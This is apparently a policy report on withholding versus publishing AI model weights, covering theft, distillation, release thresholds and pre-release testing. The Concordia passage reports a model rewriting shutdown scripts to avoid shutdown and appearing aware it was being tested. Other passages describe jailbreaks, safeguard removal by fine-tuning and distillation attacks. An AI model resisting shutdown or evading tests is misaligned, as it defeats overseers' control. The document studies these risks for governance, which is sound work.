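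Whom withholding delays also depends on how people get a substitute. If the substitute is a rival's open-weight model, withholding delays all three groups by about the same amount, because everyone can download it on the same day, including the opportunistic misusers whose rate Commey puts near zero. The gap between adversaries and defenders has to come from routes that only the well resourced can use, such as theft or private development. Commey treats each group's search as independent and acknowledges that this leaves out events that affect everyone together.

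### When release does better than control

The adversaries' rate can determine whether releasing the weights is better than offering hosted access alone. Commey derives the rate at which the better choice changes, using a simplified version of the model where harm grows in proportion to adversaries' capability.

Suppose that adversaries with immediate access would do 100 units of harm over time. Suppose also that all the other effects of release, good and bad, are worth 40 units on balance. If adversaries could never find a substitute, release would be worse than control by 60 units, or 60% of the harm they could do. Call this share θ. As substitutes become easier to find, control prevents less of the harm. Release becomes better once λS passes

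λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

With θ at 0.6, λ* is 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years. Control is better if adversaries would need longer than that on average to find a substitute, and release is better if they would need less. If the other effects of release are worth only 10 units, θ is 0.9 and the threshold falls to under four months. If the other effects are negative, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses exceed the benefits, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the other effects are worth more than 100 units, release is always better.

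Withholding weights does not delay an adversary that already has an equivalent model, so in that case the decision depends entirely on the other effects of withholding. "Our adversaries already have this" is therefore an incomplete argument for release. It also needs an estimate of how many amateurs the weights would enable.

### What the full model finds

The full model compares four policies on the assumption that harm rises more than proportionally as adversaries' lead over defenders grows. Commey ran it once with baseline inputs and then with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The welfare figures have no natural unit, so only their order and the gaps between them matter.

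| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

All the inputs are illustrative. The best window at baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation. That window is also only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards.

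The large gap between the two kinds of open release depends on assuming that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. Sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards regardless. The 62% is probably too high for a popular model, since amateurs can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

Hosted control does badly at baseline largely because Commey assumes that it delivers few benefits. Its yearly benefit to ordinary users is 0.08, about 24% of the 0.34 for open weights with safeguards. The model divides the yearly figure by 0.35 to get the total benefit, so the effect of a different assumption can be calculated. With everything else unchanged, hosted access would match immediate release if it delivered about 59% of the benefit of open weights. At about 64%, it would match the defender-first window,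 the best policy in the table. Shares that high seem plausible for a business that is happy to use an API, but not for users who must keep their data in-house.

Across the 2,048 combinations, control is the best policy in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Adversaries' speed relative to defenders has a smaller effect. Control is best in 25.3% of cases where adversaries are slowest and in 12.9% where they are fastest. Scaling up the benefits that other policies have over control reduces the share of cases where control is best from 31.5% to 6.5%. In this model, the number of amateurs and the value of open access matter at least as much as whether China or a criminal gang will get the capability anyway, which is often the focus of debates about withholding.

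When Commey narrowed the input ranges, control was best in 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%. None of these shares is a probability, and someone who favours either policy could choose defensible ranges that make it look better.

The baseline also assumes that everyone can use the weights on the day they are released. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small organisation may take much longer to start using it than a state agency. When Commey added delays of up to nine months, immediate release with safeguards did better than the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

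### What someone would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders take, what it costs them, and whether they can use the substitute legally;
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having working protection in place;
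- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much protection wider participation adds, and whether capability converts more cheaply into attack or defence;
- how often a host's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Existing figures are poor estimates of how long withholding delays a particular group. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gives some idea of when a public substitute might appear, but an adversary with a stolen copy could gain the capability sooner, and a small charity without the hardware or staff could gain it much later. Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the task. A model that finds software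 flaws well enough to replace the withheld one may still be unable to carry out an intrusion alone.

A single rate for "sophisticated adversaries" also hides a lot of variation. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that before running any tests, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would at least show when two assessments disagree only because one is about a lone graduate student and the other is about a state laboratory.

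Some of the six quantities can be measured. Hosts could count refusals of defensive work in their own logs, and security teams could record how long they take to deploy a fix after getting access. Others may remain private. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another mathematical paper on release timing, could not base its costs of delay on public data either, and reports results for a range of possible costs.

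The number of opportunistic misusers has one of the largest effects in Commey's runs and is among the hardest quantities to learn before a release. The people whom published weights would newly enable are those who stay away from a hosted model because the host is watching, so the host cannot count them as it can count customers who try to misuse the model.

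## Can withholding work if the model can be stolen or copied through its outputs?

Withholding weights delays people only while the developer keeps control of the model. The main ways to lose control are theft of the weights and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the hosted model's answers.

The damage from a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret and have the full capability with no provider monitoring its use, while defenders had only the access the developer chose to sell them. For defenders, this can be worse than publication, which would at least give them the model too. A thief who posts the file online has in effect published the model before anyone has had time to prepare.

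RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models among the most capable of their time. It cited Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers, so that leak is better evidence of the risks of controlled download than of the risks of break-ins.

### Five levels of security

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that most people now use to rate protection against weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

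| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions on routine operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
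| SL5 | The most capable institutions on top-priority operations | A major power that badly wants this particular model |

Each level includes the protections of those below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3 the company must assume an attacker may already be inside, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and lets them work only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. The size of the weights helps, because a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed.

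The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. Several told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The upper security levels are therefore less certain than the lower ones, and a company that believes it has reached SL4 could easily be wrong.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Two people told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

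That complaint about the method is reasonable, but Anthropic's own account is similar. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no other frontier developer can stop them either.

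The exclusion of insiders may explain part of the rating. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard to leave out all sophisticated insiders, where it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

The laboratories have strong reasons to improve their security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights, but a state has far more resources than a small firm. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign espionage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

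Going further would be expensive. In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, lists some of the measures needed: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer staff access. These measures could slow research. The company would bear their whole cost, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. That supports the view of Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that the US government should treat this security as a national responsibility rather than leave it to each business.

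Anthropic has also tried delaying training itself. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the time was mainly for improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", and that no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike withholding a finished model, delaying pretraining rules out theft in the meantime, because the weights do not exist yet. But six weeks is short for the kind of changes Rosen describes, and Amodei did not name a RAND level that the company had to reach before starting.

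### Copying a model through its outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require stealing the strong model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and outsiders can do the same with a hosted model. The provider can refuse suspicious customers and hide some of the model's reasoning, but it still has to send useful outputs to paying customers.

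In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the traffic involved coding and using software tools. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

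The post includes no replies from the three companies. It describes the evidence linking them to the accounts, such as technical data about the requests, but does not publish that data. Anthropic competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so its account needs some outside support. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The accusation therefore no longer depends on one company, although the US government is not neutral about Chinese AI either.

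Other companies worry more about the reaction to these accusations. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter supporting open weights, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's defence of distillation as a "widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. The signatories also point out that intruders can breach closed models.

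Anthropic accepts that ordinary distillation is legitimate, so the two sides mostly disagree about where misuse begins and what governments should do about it. For a decision to withhold weights, this dispute matters less than how much of the dangerous capability distillation transfers, because a model distilled with permission can be just as dangerous as one distilled without it.

### How much capability distillation transfers

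Amodei writes in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, but not all the way to it. The model trained on the outputs must also already be capable, and its developer still needs a lot of computing power. Distillation is therefore an option for AI companies, and for states that work with them, rather than for criminals.

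Copying a model through its outputs may not transfer all its skills equally. When the British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading US models. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn. The institutes had switched off such filters on the US models for the test.

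If this is right, filters that stop misuse also protect against copying, which would be an advantage of hosted access. But the evidence is weak. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training hacking skills, and Chinese models had trailed on these tests since early 2025. The gap also narrowed within weeks, when Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's next model improved sharply. A developer that uses another model's outputs to teach its own model general programming can presumably add the hacking skills through its own training.

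Anthropic has tested its defences more directly by training base models on transcripts of Claude's work and measuring the improvement. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts and the resulting model gets better at coding, hacking or biology. Even the smallest of the three alleged campaigns involved 15 times as many exchanges, though one transcript may contain several exchanges. According to the commentary on the August report, shortening and rewriting the visible reasoning clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

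The know-how behind a model can also leak, separately from its weights and outputs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines this know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, and a rival that learns how to train a comparable model doesn't need to steal one.

### What happens when the routes combine

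An adversary can pursue several routes at once and needs only one to work. Suppose theft succeeds at a constant rate of 0.2 a year and distillation at 0.5 a year, and that the two are independent. The chance that neither has succeeded by time *t* is

e^(−0.2*t*) × e^(−0.5*t*) = e^(−0.7*t*).

The rates add up to 0.7, so the average delay is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 years. Theft alone would have taken five years on average and distillation alone two. The figures are invented, but they show which improvements would help most:

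| Change | Combined rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.4 years |
| Theft becomes impossible | 0.50 | 2.0 years |
| Distillation becomes half as likely | 0.45 | 2.2 years |
| Distillation becomes impossible | 0.20 | 5.0 years |
| Distillation becomes impossible and theft twice as likely | 0.40 | 2.5 years |

With these rates, perfect weight security adds only about seven months, because distillation remains the faster route. Halving the distillation rate adds more time. The table row for the halved rate also applies if only half of distilled models are good enough for the harmful task.

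The last line no longer assumes that the routes are independent. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly. A developer that closes one route should therefore expect less extra delay than the simple sum suggests.

These delays apply to an adversary that can attempt both theft and distillation. An amateur can attempt neither and has to wait until someone else publishes a copy. If one theft in ten ended in publication, and half of the distilled models came out as open weights, published copies would appear at a rate of 0.02 (theft) + 0.25 (distillation) = 0.27 a year, an average wait of 3.7 years. Distillation accounts for nearly all of that rate, and Amodei notes that many of the companies he accuses release their weights, so guarding the outputs may matter more than guarding the weight file for keeping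 a capability from amateurs.

### What security a threshold should require

The security level should depend on whom the developer is trying to keep the model from. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, similarly ties security to what a model could do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help expert teams create far worse weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends roughly SL4 security.

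The reasoning is sound, because a state with a weapons programme gains little from a model that helps beginners. But precautions against opportunists seem too weak even for the first case, because a criminal group could sell the weights to beginners, and a hacktivist or an angry employee could post them for anyone to use. SL3 is designed to stop these people, so it looks like a sensible minimum for any model that a developer withholds because it is dangerous. If the danger is that a hostile state would have the model, the minimum is SL4, or SL5 if a major power is determined to get it.

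By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic may fall just short of the lower requirement and would fail the higher one. Anthropic also recommends SL4 for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it unilaterally. Work on SL5 is at an even earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres, is a first revision.

A developer with imperfect security can still gain a lot by withholding. At SL3, withholding keeps the model from nearly everyone except capable states and some insiders. Even if a state steals the weights, amateurs still don't have them, and the developer can help defenders through hosted access, which is less risky than publishing. Withholding achieves little only when security is so poor that a public leak is likely within months, or when the state that stole the weights was the only adversary that mattered.

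Theft is a particular problem for developers that normally publish their weights. A company that plans to release a model in a few weeks has little commercial reason to guard the weights until then. If final tests show that the model is too dangerous to publish, the company has to protect weights that may have been poorly guarded for months. It would need stronger security before training finished, when it didn't yet know whether the model was dangerous. The developer's location also matters. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. A developer there may be able to keep a model from the public but not from its own government.

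## Should the limit for open weights be lower than the limit for hosted models?

If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the filters or switch the model off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. By March 2026 people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

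The case for a lower limit starts from the fact that a test of a hosted product measures what customers can do while the provider is watching. People who download the weights have no such oversight, and the refusals trained into the model seldom last. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

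Some open models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Other people can also make a published model more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they can combine it with other models, build it into an agent that uses tools, or compress it to run on cheaper machines, without the developer's knowledge. Better techniques keep appearing after release. A host that learns of one can retest its model and add a safeguard. An open-weight developer can retest too, but can apply the results only to its next release.

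Open weights should be judged by the most that a capable user could get from them at any later date, which nobody can measure on the day of release. A worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer retrains its own model for harmful tasks, covers the techniques that exist today, and a safety margin has to cover the rest. The margin is needed only until people can download a much stronger model, because the old one then adds little risk. It also has to be larger for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

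### The reasoning worked through one case

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary model, with the open model measured as released and the proprietary model as deployed. They divide the risk from a model into three parts. Enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards. The deployment environment covers the conditions in which people use it, including any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. How much of this risk is tolerable depends on society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

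They don't say how much lower the limit should be, but a hypothetical example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a hosted model can sometimes break into a company's network from start to finish. Each year 1,000 people try once to use it for this, and the host's filters and bans stop 90% of the attempts. Society will tolerate ten successful break-ins a year. Since 100 attempts get past the host, the model is acceptable if it succeeds in no more than 10% of them.

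If the developer publishes the weights, the acceptable success rate falls in steps:

| Situation | Attempts nobody stops | Gain from adapting the model | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | none | 10% |
| Published, so there are no filters or bans | 1,000 | none | 1% |
| Twice as many people try, because nobody is watching | 2,000 | none | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning and better tools double the success rate | 2,000 | ×2 | 0.25% |

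In general, if society tolerates *H* successes, *N* people try, the host stops a share *b* of them and adaptation multiplies the success rate by *g*, the limit on the success rate measured before release is

*p* = *H* / (*N*(1 − *b*)*g*).

A model that succeeds 3% of the time would be acceptable to host, because it would lead to about three break-ins a year, but publishing its weights would lead to 120 a year.

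The last three rows of the table correspond to the environment, the threat source and the capability. Tse and colleagues explain why it is reasonable to apply the doubling to all 2,000 people, even though most of them could not improve a model themselves. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and a professional team can post an altered version that ordinary users then run.

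### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The example assumes that a host's safeguards stop 90% of attempts. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with and without additional guardrails. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes these guardrails as filters on the provider's side, which downloaders would not get.

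DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia ran 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026): 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave, and 7 of how well it resists attacks on its safeguards. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol.

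In the result that drew most attention, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a separate test in October by a Chinese safety group also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

These percentages may not carry over to real use, because Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of knowing it was in a test, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. It also found little ability to replicate or to act covertly over long periods, so rewriting a script in a test is far from escaping control. Still, the result is some evidence that open release can increase the risk of loss of control, at least where users run the model without guardrails of their own. Tse and colleagues left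 this risk off their list for lack of substantial evidence, but plan to add it if such evidence appears.

The misuse results are more relevant to where to set a limit for published weights. When Concordia's testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and adapted them as they went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A single figure, such as the 90% in the example, would hide how much the benefit of guardrails varied between kinds of harm.

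Concordia accessed the model only through an API and did not alter its weights. Its figures for the unguarded model are therefore closer to the second row of the table than to the last. They show how the model behaves without the filters, and a team that retrained the model might get more out of it. V4 Pro was less capable than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas, yet Concordia still saw a deployment risk in releasing it without external guardrails.

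### Objections to separate limits

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Another non-profit, Far.ai, tested two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request, according to The Next Web. Anthropic calls its own safeguards imperfect. The blog Educated Guesswork describes guardrails as only modestly effective even on hosted models, and concludes that policy should focus on the downstream harms of misuse.

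In the example, a host that stops half of the attempts has a limit of 2%, and one that stops none has a limit of 1%. Both are well above 0.25%, so weak safeguards narrow the gap without closing it. A host can also repair a safeguard after it fails. Anthropic tested three generations of its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and its automated attacker did at least as well against each as the best outside hackers had. That suggests every generation had weaknesses, but Anthropic could keep replacing the filters. Hosts can also withdraw access. People reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and the US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Nobody could carry out such an order for weights that people had already downloaded.

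A stronger objection is that some harms hardly depend on how the developer releases the model. A host can stop only the misuse it recognises. A request for synthesis instructions is suspicious in itself, but a request for a hundred friendly comments about a politician may come from a campaign office or a foreign intelligence service. If the host's filters can't tell the two apart, *b* is close to zero and most of the gap disappears. Some difference remains because a host can put hidden marks in its output to show that a machine wrote it, and Tse and colleagues note that users of open weights can avoid or remove such marks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists as unsettled whether capability predicts harm better than release format does. The sensible response is to set the gap separately for each danger, probably wide for biological weapons, where Concordia's guardrails helped most, and narrow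 for persuasion.

Running costs could even reverse the order of the two limits. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, although it uses only 49 billion at a time. If the cost of hardware kept out 90% of the 2,000 people in the example, the limit for open weights would rise to 2.5%, above the 2% limit for a host that stops only half of the attempts. Tse and colleagues accept that, because of hardware costs, the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers.

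But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware. NC Bench (2026), a site that compares models on editing fiction, ran the August version of V4 Pro through the cloud company DigitalOcean for about 1.4 cents a task. Cloud companies can monitor and ban customers, which may restore some oversight, but an attacker can look for the company that monitors least. Running costs also usually fall, and a limit for published weights has to hold for as long as the model is useful to attackers, so today's costs are a poor basis for it.

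Another objection is that separate limits are unfair, because a company that hosts its model can sell an ability that an open-weight developer may not release, which helps firms that are already dominant. A uniform limit on capability would avoid this, but in the example, a limit of 10% would allow the model that leads to 120 break-ins, while a limit of 0.25% would forbid hosting a model that leads to three.

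A better uniform test would apply the same limit to expected harm and give a developer credit only for safeguards that outsiders have tested. A host with poor filters, or one whose weights were likely to be stolen and published, would then face a limit close to the one for open weights. This still favours hosting, but only where hosting reduces the harm. DeepSeek's new policy is compatible with such a test because it requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights. Government practice does not always favour closed firms. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House review of cyber risk covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones.

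### Safeguards that could survive publication

Technical methods could produce weights that pass the lower limit, or even bring the two limits closer together. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data reduces the success rate. If it cut the rate in the example from 3% to 0.2%, the developer could publish the weights. Making a model resist later retraining reduces *g*, the gain from adaptation. Removing that gain would raise the limit only from 0.25% to 0.5%, because open weights would still lack a hosted model's filters and bans.

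Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. One filtering method needed less than 1% as much computing as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering works poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. One attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss.

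Results from specialised biology models are also discouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities despite filtering. Results for language models look somewhat better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones.

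A newer method adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, then, every 50 training steps, trained the model to predict some of the removed text worse. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to retrain the model until it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

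| Method, in a model of about 1 billion parameters | Retraining text needed (tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage grew with size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, and performance on general text hardly changed. But the largest model's training text contained roughly 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of it. Raising a very low cost twentyfold might deter an amateur, but it would not stop a professional team. The models were also tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

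A developer can also train a model on dangerous material but store most of that knowledge in a part that can be deleted before release. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology, for example, most of the learning went into the virology module, so deleting that module should leave a model that knows little virology. In a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects, deletion worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and it held up about as well when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. When half of the training data had no subject labels, the method removed knowledge better than filtering the data did.

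With this method, a developer could use a single training run to host the full model for vetted laboratories and publish a version without the sensitive modules. The method is still experimental. Roland and colleagues have tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters and have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. They report that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in its products.

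More capable models may also be able to work out the missing knowledge for themselves. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* discusses this objection, and one reply it gives is that re-deriving virology takes far more computing than already knowing it, so deletion would still slow an attacker down. In the experiments, deletion left larger models further behind unmodified models of the same size, but the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. A large enough model could therefore exceed a limit set at a fixed level of dangerous ability, even after the developer has deleted the module.

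## What can be measured before a release?

A limit on dangerous capabilities only works if someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. A developer can use five kinds of evidence before publishing weights. The evidence most directly relevant to harm is also the most expensive and slowest to gather.

| Measure | What it covers | Cost | How a developer could game it | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
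| Training compute | Computing that went into training | Almost none | Copy a stronger model's outputs, or move the work to fine-tuning | Misses more dangerous models each year |
| General benchmarks | Broad skill in science, mathematics or programming | Hours or days | Train on the test questions | Either way, since the link to harm is indirect |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Skill at steps towards a particular harm | Weeks | Make little effort to draw out the ability | Too low if attackers try harder, too high if the real obstacles are practical |
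| Uplift trials | Whether people do better with the model | Months, and many volunteers | Recruit too few people, or the wrong ones | Misses moderate effects and dates quickly |
| Comparison with reference models | What the release adds to existing models | Testing several models equally hard | Pick the most dangerous model available as the reference | Hides the total risk |

### Training compute and general benchmarks

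Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer knows it before any testing starts, and outsiders can often estimate it, which is why some laws use it to decide which models to regulate. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and every model a developer could train below the limit is harmless.

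The second condition gets harder to meet as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of four or five each year, although the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of ten. If it falls by a factor of four each year, a capability that needs all of the permitted compute today would need a sixteenth of it in two years.

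A model can also become more capable without much more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and that a model can do better by working longer on each question. Regulators could try to measure the compute a model uses when it runs, but *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that efficiency gains will erode any limit based on that measure in the same way. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but a low figure is poor evidence that an untested model is safe.

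General benchmarks measure ability more directly, but easy ones can fail to separate models that differ widely on harder ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 97.1% on a mathematics competition where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Inkling scored 54.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

One advantage of general benchmarks is that developers advertise with the scores, so they have little reason to make a model look weaker than it is. They have more reason to do so on a test of dangerous ability, because a low score lets them publish the weights.

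### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests consist of questions or exercises about steps towards a specific harm, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated network. Many reports on open models instead give the rate at which the model refused harmful requests, which matters little once anyone can retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to nearly zero without making it less capable.

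In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They found no standard procedure for such tests. The results depend on the training examples, training settings and type of modification, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

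Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

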